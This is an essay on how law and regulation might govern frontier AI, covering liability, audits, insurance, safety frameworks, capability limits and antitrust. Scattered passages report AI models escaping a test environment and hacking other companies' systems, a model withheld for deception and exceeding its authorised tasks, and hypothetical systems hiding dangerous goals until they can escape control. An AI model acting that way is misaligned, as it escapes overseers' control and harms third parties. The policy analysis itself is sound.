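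**Regulatory markets** would give private firms a larger role. In the version Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes. Hadfield sees this as a way to bring private investment and innovation into regulation, which might help with the shortage of expertise.

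Competition among regulators could just as easily favour the most lenient one, as it seems to have done among private food auditors. To prevent that, government has to measure outcomes well enough to catch a lax regulator. It could do this for common failures, such as chatbots that give children dangerous advice, but for rare catastrophes it might see no clear sign of laxity until one happens.

Hadfield's separate proposal for a national register of frontier models could strengthen any of these systems. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they had trained and tested each model, and businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered one. The government could then quickly stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration, which none of the three state laws allows. Suspension would have less effect on a model that a company used only internally.

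**Certification in return for legal protection** would give developers a reason to accept voluntary checks. Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers who apply. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what the certificate requires. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion to lose faced expected damages of $40 million a year from an untested model. Suppose all of those damages came from customers' misuse. If the certificate required the $50 million tests, this developer would turn it down. A developer with between $25 billion and $50 billion to lose would accept, and safety would improve because it would run tests that liability alone would not have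 led it to run. But if the certificate required only $10 million of paperwork, even the $20 billion developer would accept. The risk of an accident would not change, and victims could no longer sue.

Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball, make much the same objection, warning that a broad legal shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model and even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented it. Someone would still have to decide what the best precautions were, and auditors do not yet have an accepted standard to apply.

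## Liability for harm caused by frontier AI

People whom a model has already harmed get no help from an audit and have to rely mainly on tort law, which lets them sue for injuries and applies to frontier developers without any new statute. The main injury lawsuits so far concern harm to individuals, so lawyers have to infer from older cases how courts would handle a catastrophe.

### A cyberattack in court

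Suppose a criminal with little technical skill opens an account with the $20 billion developer from the earlier example, gets around its model's safety filters and has the model write a computer worm. The worm disables hospitals and factories, causing $100 billion in damage. The criminal has no money, so a hospital sues the developer. This case is invented, but *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a news report that a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data.

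**Duty.** The hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, even without a contract between them. It therefore doesn't matter that the hospital never used the model.

The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses. A factory that lost a week's sales because its supplier's computers failed would probably have no claim. If such losses made up $60 billion of a $100 billion total, the developer would owe at most $40 billion even if it lost every case. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill some of these gaps by borrowing from criminal law, so that a developer would have to take care not to release a model that breaks into computers. This would help victims more if the model carried out the attack itself than if it only wrote the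 code.

Breaking a safety statute or falling short of industry standards would be strong evidence of negligence, but complying with them is not normally a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a lack of reasonable care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Likewise, if frontier developers all dropped the same test to keep up with each other, none could use the others' behaviour as a defence.

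**The criminal's role.** Courts now tend to hold that a criminal's act breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies have publicly warned about this kind of misuse, so they would find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would harm society. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on liability for AI as they do on liability for guns.

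The hospital must also prove that reasonable care would have prevented the attack. If the criminal could have used a rival's model instead, the developer will argue that better safeguards would have made no difference. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese models anyone can download would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. As more such models appear, it becomes harder to hold any one developer responsible. Some victims may never learn that the attacker used AI.

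If the model counts as a product, the hospital may be able to use product liability law, parts of which are stricter than negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Product liability would also not cover some important dangers, because it usually requires a company to have sold or distributed something. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. OpenAI had not supplied that model to a customer, so negligence law fits the incident better.

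A hospital that wins on every point still has to collect from the same $20 billion as everyone else the worm harmed. If all $100 billion of losses were recoverable, each victim would get at most 20% of its losses.

These obstacles also weaken deterrence. Suppose victims have an even chance of winning on each of duty, care and causation, and that the three are independent. They would win one case in eight, and the developer's expected damages from an untested model would fall from $40 million a year to $5 million.

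### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for AI. One argument is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring. Suppose that answering some kind of security question is worth $100 to the public, earns the developer $1 and causes $5 of expected harm through misuse. The developer would refuse to answer under strict liability, but under negligence it could answer without paying for the harm if a court agreed that the benefits justified the risk.

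Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, would deal with this problem by subsidising beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's choice about any particular answer. The developer would still lose $4 by answering the security question unless the government paid it for that kind of answer. No agency could easily administer such payments for a model with millions of uses.

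Weil's case for strict liability is strongest for dangers that nobody knows how to prevent. If a model does something that current science cannot predict or prevent, a court may be unable to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court took this approach to medicines in 2014, holding that a company could be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

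That is a good answer in principle, but it depends on courts being willing to let juries find a release unreasonable. Ramakrishnan also suggests that judges may often need to dismiss misuse claims early, to avoid discouraging useful capabilities. If a judge followed that advice too readily, a jury would never decide whether the release was reasonable.

A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts already apply strict liability to people who use explosives, but they have generally refused to extend it to companies that sell dangerous things for others to use. It would also be hard to decide which capabilities qualify, because defending computers requires many of the same skills as attacking them.

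Shavell found that limited assets weaken care less under negligence than under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan also applies this finding to the size of a disaster. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release may persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that this gives a company's lawyers a reason to argue for good safety practice that they would lack under strict liability.

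### Damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a different response to insolvency. Because courts cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, Weil would have them award punitive damages for that risk earlier, in smaller cases. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes the kind of case Weil has in mind, in which a system reveals dangerous goals before it can do much harm. A more capable system might have hidden those goals until it could escape human control.

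Suppose an untested model from the $20 billion developer has four such near misses a year, and a tested one has two. The yearly chance of the $100 billion accident is again 0.2% without tests and 0.1% with them. The developer can't pay for $80 billion of that harm, so an untested model creates $160 million a year of expected harm for which no court could collect damages. Punitive damages of $40 million for each near miss would recover this amount. The table leaves out ordinary compensation for the near misses.

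| Precaution | Cost | Punitive damages | Expected damages for a catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $160 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| Tests that reduce both risks | $50 million | $80 million | $20 million | $150 million |
| A filter that stops only the near misses | $10 million | $0 | $40 million | $50 million |

Without the filter, the developer runs the tests, as it would if it could pay for the whole catastrophe. If the filter is available, the developer uses that instead, which avoids all the punitive damages but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil recognises this problem. To solve it, the damages would have to depend heavily on how far preventing one kind of small accident also reduces the chance of a large one. A court would find that very hard to estimate, and the method would do little about disasters that come without warning.

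Current law does not allow such awards. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil points out that punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil also proposes requiring insurance for training and deploying advanced AI and using part of any punitive damages to fund safety research.

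### Making rivals share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other developers should cover the rest. Similarly, American insurance companies already contribute to funds that pay the customers of failed insurers. Friedman expects shared liability to make developers watch each other, share safety tools and perhaps agree on common audits.

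If four equally risky rivals shared the $80 billion that the developer in the cyberattack case could not pay, each would owe $20 billion. The developer's tests would save each rival $20 million a year in expected costs, or $80 million in total. The developer would need another $30 million a year to make testing worthwhile. The rivals could easily pay that together, but none would pay it alone because it is more than each would save, so they would have to cooperate. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to allow such agreements.

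Sharing liability among rivals could make a developer less careful, because others would pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main safeguard would make the responsible company exhaust its own money first, so that its incentive to be careful is no weaker than it is now. Each rival's share would also depend on how risky it was. But the measures of risk Friedman suggests, such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, mostly reflect the size of the business. A developer that tested its models would owe as much as an equally large one that did not, unless the formula also measured care.

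Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, US reactor operators share the cost when an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance. Kierans and colleagues note that the Act also caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, so victims of a larger disaster could still go unpaid. Sharing liability among AI developers would have a similar limit. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and sharing a cost that large would probably bankrupt even the developers that had been careful.

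### Regulation first, or contracts first

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should supplement regulation, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Court cases can take years or decades, and most settle before a ruling that could guide other companies. Tort law also does little about harms such as election interference, which cause no physical injury or property damage. But it can fill gaps until regulation is in place, and many separate courts may be harder to lobby than one agency.

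Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that article, argued in The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 Ramakrishnan considered regulation urgent because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging.

Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for danger. A test that reveals a risk may become evidence that the company knew about it, which could expose the company to punitive damages. Strict liability would not remove this problem, because proof of recklessness would still increase the award. A company facing a judgment it cannot pay may also take further risks to try to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan suggests penalties for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, and personal liability for executives who did not employ independent investigators before a catastrophe. These measures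 would help, but Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough without rules enforced in advance.

Dean Ball, who proposed legal protection for certified developers, wants a narrower role for tort law. Contracts can settle many disputes between a developer and its customers in advance. Ball objects to letting individual judges and juries decide highly technical questions, and he doubts that the threat of lawsuits reliably makes companies safer. He also expects lawyers to stretch any new liability rule to cover ordinary business.

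The evidence on food poisoning gives some support to Ball's doubts about deterrence. But contracts between developers and customers can't help the hospital in the cyberattack case, because it has no contract with the developer. Weil would hold the developer liable in some such cases, particularly where the criminal cannot pay. Ball accepts that contracts do not deal with catastrophes and some other harms to third parties. The two disagree most about less severe harm to third parties. If courts reject claims for such harm to save legal expense, the victims bear the loss even when the developer was careless.

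### The lawsuits so far

The first important ruling came in a suit that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design. The ruling did not decide whether the company was responsible for the death, and no jury did either, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four related ones.

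OpenAI faces similar claims. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued in August 2025, and seven more suits followed on a single day in November. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on mental health. If evidence supports the allegation, the case would be a direct example of competition reducing care.

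A suit filed in December 2025 concerns a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. The victim was not using the chatbot, so this case is closer to the hospital's.

When a chatbot encourages suicide or a murderous delusion, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone. This would spare victims much of the cost of finding expert witnesses. It would help less in the cyberattack case, because a model that writes useful code for a criminal has not obviously malfunctioned.

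Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. State lawsuits can help where individuals cannot afford to sue. But these complaints concern harm to users and the people around them, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a disaster in which a criminal used AI to harm thousands of people.

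### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million. Its lawyers blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Lawsuits may therefore have contributed to the failure, but they were not the only cause.

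In early December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. If the price were $32 million and the debts exactly $50 million, the sale would bring in 64 cents for each dollar owed, before the costs of the bankruptcy and any new claims from injured users. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people still suing then have to compete with its other creditors. Families who settled in January had an advantage because Google, a much richer company, was part of the agreement.

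Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. A developer that could pay for an accident on the day it happens may be unable to pay by the time a court decides the case, especially if its value depends on expected future profits. However, Character.AI was much smaller than the leading frontier developers, so its bankruptcy does not show that they would be unable to pay similar claims.

A bankrupt AI company's remaining assets may also pose risks. Character.AI's assets include its models and its users' private conversations. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and privacy. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that this notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court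 should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows whether the company collected the data lawfully. Restricting their sale would protect users but could leave less money to compensate people harmed by the company's chatbots.

### New liability laws in Europe and America

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

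Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, including injury, damage to private property and lost personal data. After the cyberattack, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital would not. If the model was defective, the criminal's part in the attack would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. The patient would still have to persuade a court that the lack of better safeguards made the model defective, which is much less obvious than it is for a car with faulty brakes.

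A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by a company's fault. According to Kierans and colleagues, the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. The hospital would therefore depend on the ordinary law of its own country.

Two US Senate bills would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under federal rules based on product liability. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information about those systems. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

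California no longer lets developers defend themselves by claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights to sue. These chatbot measures deal mainly with harm to users and would do little for the victims of a cyberattack.

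### What insurers cover

Insurance could cover damages that a developer cannot pay, but some insurers want less exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including AIG and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company that relies on a general liability policy may therefore have no cover for harm caused by its chatbot.

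Other insurers see AI coverage as a business opportunity. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy could protect a business whose chatbot gives customers wrong information, but that is a far smaller risk than a $100 billion cyberattack.

*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, strict liability for some of the harm it causes, and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody will insure. Insurers would struggle to set the safety-based premiums that compulsory cover needs, because they have no record of AI-caused catastrophes comparable to the millions of past claims they use to price car insurance.

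## How rivalry between companies and countries has affected safety rules

Developers worry about falling behind less careful rivals, and governments worry about their companies falling behind foreign ones. In 2025 and 2026 developers wrote this worry into their safety frameworks, and the federal government used it to argue against state AI laws. Some developers nevertheless held back models to their own disadvantage.

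### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

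OpenAI's clause has some logic, because its extra safeguards prevent less harm if a criminal can already get the same help from a careless rival's model. But if every developer had such a clause, the least careful company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards, since each would only need slightly stronger ones than that company. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly warned that it might adopt its own measures only if other developers adopted similar ones.

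Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes rivalry between developers as a collective action problem. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. The policy now makes some promises depend on what competitors do, including two about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the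 pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable models | To delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
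| Competitors are close behind and some have weak safeguards | No specific promise |

The last row describes the race that most worries regulators. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the promises don't cover, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause. That leaves the decision to its managers when competition is strongest.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. This loss of trust matters because Askell and colleagues found that companies cooperate more readily when they expect others to cooperate. Still, a company gives its rivals more reason to be careful by promising to match their care than by promising to be careful regardless, provided each company can see what the others are doing. Anthropic concedes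 that it will often lack this information, which an outside audit could supply.

California's law adds little here, because a developer that uses an exit clause in its framework is still following the framework. The voluntary policies also may not be the documents that the law enforces. Anthropic handles California's requirements separately where they differ from its policy, and OpenAI has a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its older policy.

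### Models that developers held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

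OpenAI had already slowed down in August, after one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems and another appeared to approach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

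In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model.

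These cases are evidence against the simplest race models, in which every developer does better by being careless. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold GPT-6.1. The government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market that June, which gave every American developer another reason for caution. Moonshot's choice is better evidence of concern for outsiders, since most victims of a cyberattack would not be its customers. None of the delays lasted long enough to show what a developer would do if caution meant permanently falling behind its rivals.

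### A shared limit and how to cheat it

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and said its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". In their proposal, Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

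OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. At one in five, it would be 5, so better models have lower scores.

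Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to a limit based on loss alone. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, and this can make it far more capable without changing the pretraining loss. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models uses a capability score that combines many tests:

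| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The score is Anthropic's own version of a public index, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI. However, OpenAI's Pachocki had also acknowledged that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining.

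According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan also warned that a developer could shift the number by changing how it trains the model or the format of the test. Another of Kaplan's objections was that a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of cheating, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about a subtler one, such as an unusual way of dividing text into pieces.

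Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers will make discoveries they cannot use under the limit, so progress could jump if the limit ended or one developer broke it. They still support the proposal, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time and others could improve it.

Kaplan would instead combine a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. This approach would be harder to cheat than a single number, but it would require deep access that few auditors have had.

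### Antitrust law

Developers that agree with each other to slow down may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone who wins a private suit can collect three times their losses. If four developers agreed not to release models above some limit, their customers would get less capable products than they would under competition.

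Safety is a weak defence for competitors accused of breaking US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful.

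Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, as long as companies don't use them to shut out a rival. In a 1988 case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity. A common method for testing AI models would therefore be easier to defend than a joint delay. A limit that each developer adopted independently, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, would also be easier to defend. However, a court can infer an agreement from companies' conduct.

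Companies can also jointly ask a legislature for a limit without breaking antitrust law. A statutory limit would avoid most of the legal risk and bind developers that refused to join.

### Washington against the states

The federal executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override one, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after the House had passed a ten-year version.

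Supporters of a single federal rule object that a large state can set policy for the whole country, because a developer will not train a separate model for California. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling suggests that this alone does not make a state law invalid. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

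New York dropped its proposed ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models when it moved towards California's text, so pressure for uniform rules has already made one state's law less strict than proposed. The states have not, however, competed to attract developers with ever weaker rules.

### The argument about China

Opponents of strict rules argue that such rules would give China the lead in AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges the concern, noting that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

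A safety rule's effect on a developer's lead depends on whether it delays each release by a fixed time or slows development itself. If American developers were six months ahead, a 30-day test before each release would reduce the lead in released models to about five months. The lead need not shrink further with each new model, because the developer can train the next one during the test. A permanent burden, such as OpenAI's 20% computing overhead for monitoring, could slow every later model. Some safety rules help protect the lead by improving security, which makes a developer's model less likely to be stolen.

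China also regulates its AI developers. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the government, although these rules mostly concern political content.

A country or bloc with a large market can make foreign companies follow its rules. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe will usually comply if that costs less than leaving. But companies can also withhold products. In 2024, Meta kept some Llama models from European users because of regulatory uncertainty. Control over market access also gives a regulator little power over a model that a foreign company or army uses only internally.

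Safety rules are hardest to enforce on models that anyone can download. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so anyone can now run a copy, remove its safeguards and keep using it whatever Moonshot or a regulator later decides. The Illinois audits will examine the largest developers covered by state law, not every foreign model that an American business downloads. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from the training data is more useful here than a filter, because a user would have to train the model on the missing material.

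### How banks and food importers came under common rules

American banks made a similar argument in the 1980s. After Latin American governments stopped repaying their loans in 1982, regulators wanted banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, that could operate with less.

Suppose shareholders expect a 10% return and lenders 5%. A bank that funds a $100 loan with $4 of capital and $96 of borrowing pays $5.20 a year for the money. With $8 of capital it pays $5.40. The difference looks small, but it could decide which bank wins a large loan. (The example ignores taxes, and a safer bank might pay its lenders less.)

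In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint proposal for minimum bank capital. Foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York and London had reason to fear they would have to meet it too, which gave Japan and other countries an incentive to negotiate. The Basel Committee's accord of July 1988 required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

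The accord was not a treaty and the Committee could not punish anyone, so national supervisors made it enforceable by writing it into their own rules. They could already inspect banks' books and restrict what banks did. From 1991, American law also required the Federal Reserve to consider whether a foreign bank's home country supervised it properly before letting it open a branch. To reach agreement, the accord let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which suited Japanese banks until Japanese share prices collapsed.

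Food regulators used importers to hold foreign producers to domestic safety standards. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, an American importer must analyse the hazards in each food, evaluate the foreign supplier, and check that the supplier's methods provide the same level of health protection as American rules. For the most serious hazards, the importer must normally have the supplier's premises audited every year.

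The FDA can enforce the rule because the importer is in the United States, even if the farm is not. Each shipment's customs entry names the responsible importer, and the FDA can inspect that importer's records and stop its food at the border. In 2019, the agency sent its first warning letter under the rule to a Florida importer whose tahini was linked to a Salmonella outbreak.

A comparable AI rule could require a cloud company to check a foreign developer's safety tests before selling access to the developer's model. That would cover many businesses that use Chinese models, but not a programmer who downloads one at home, because a download involves no physical shipment for an importer to sign for.

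On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, while the group that founded the Basel accord on bank capital did not include China. But the Basel accord set a minimum capital ratio that supervisors could check, and national agencies were ready to enforce it. The Compact would need something similar to achieve more than the voluntary promises companies made in Seoul.

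### Calls for a ban and calls to wait

Some politicians think standards, audits and liability are too weak for the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

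Supporters of a ban have a serious argument. Courts cannot collect damages from a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe, and auditors may be unable to tell whether a model is deceiving them. A standard would also have to specify a safe level of capability, which nobody has established and a ban does not require.

The bill still has to define what it prohibits, and Reason magazine objects that it would criminalise today's AI. An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue unless other countries joined it. Supporters of an international ban would have to work out how to check compliance, a problem that Altman and Brockman also left open.

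Others think even the existing rules are premature, and they can cite some good examples from the technology. According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations at which the three state laws begin to apply. If Anthropic counts operations as those laws do, the threshold already excludes some of the models that lawmakers most wanted to cover.

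Waiting would let lawmakers choose better measures. It would do little harm if the first serious accidents were small enough to learn from, but far more if an early accident were irreversible. The outdated threshold doesn't establish which is more likely, but California's law already requires the state to review its definitions every year, so lawmakers can correct the threshold without banning the technology or abandoning the rules.
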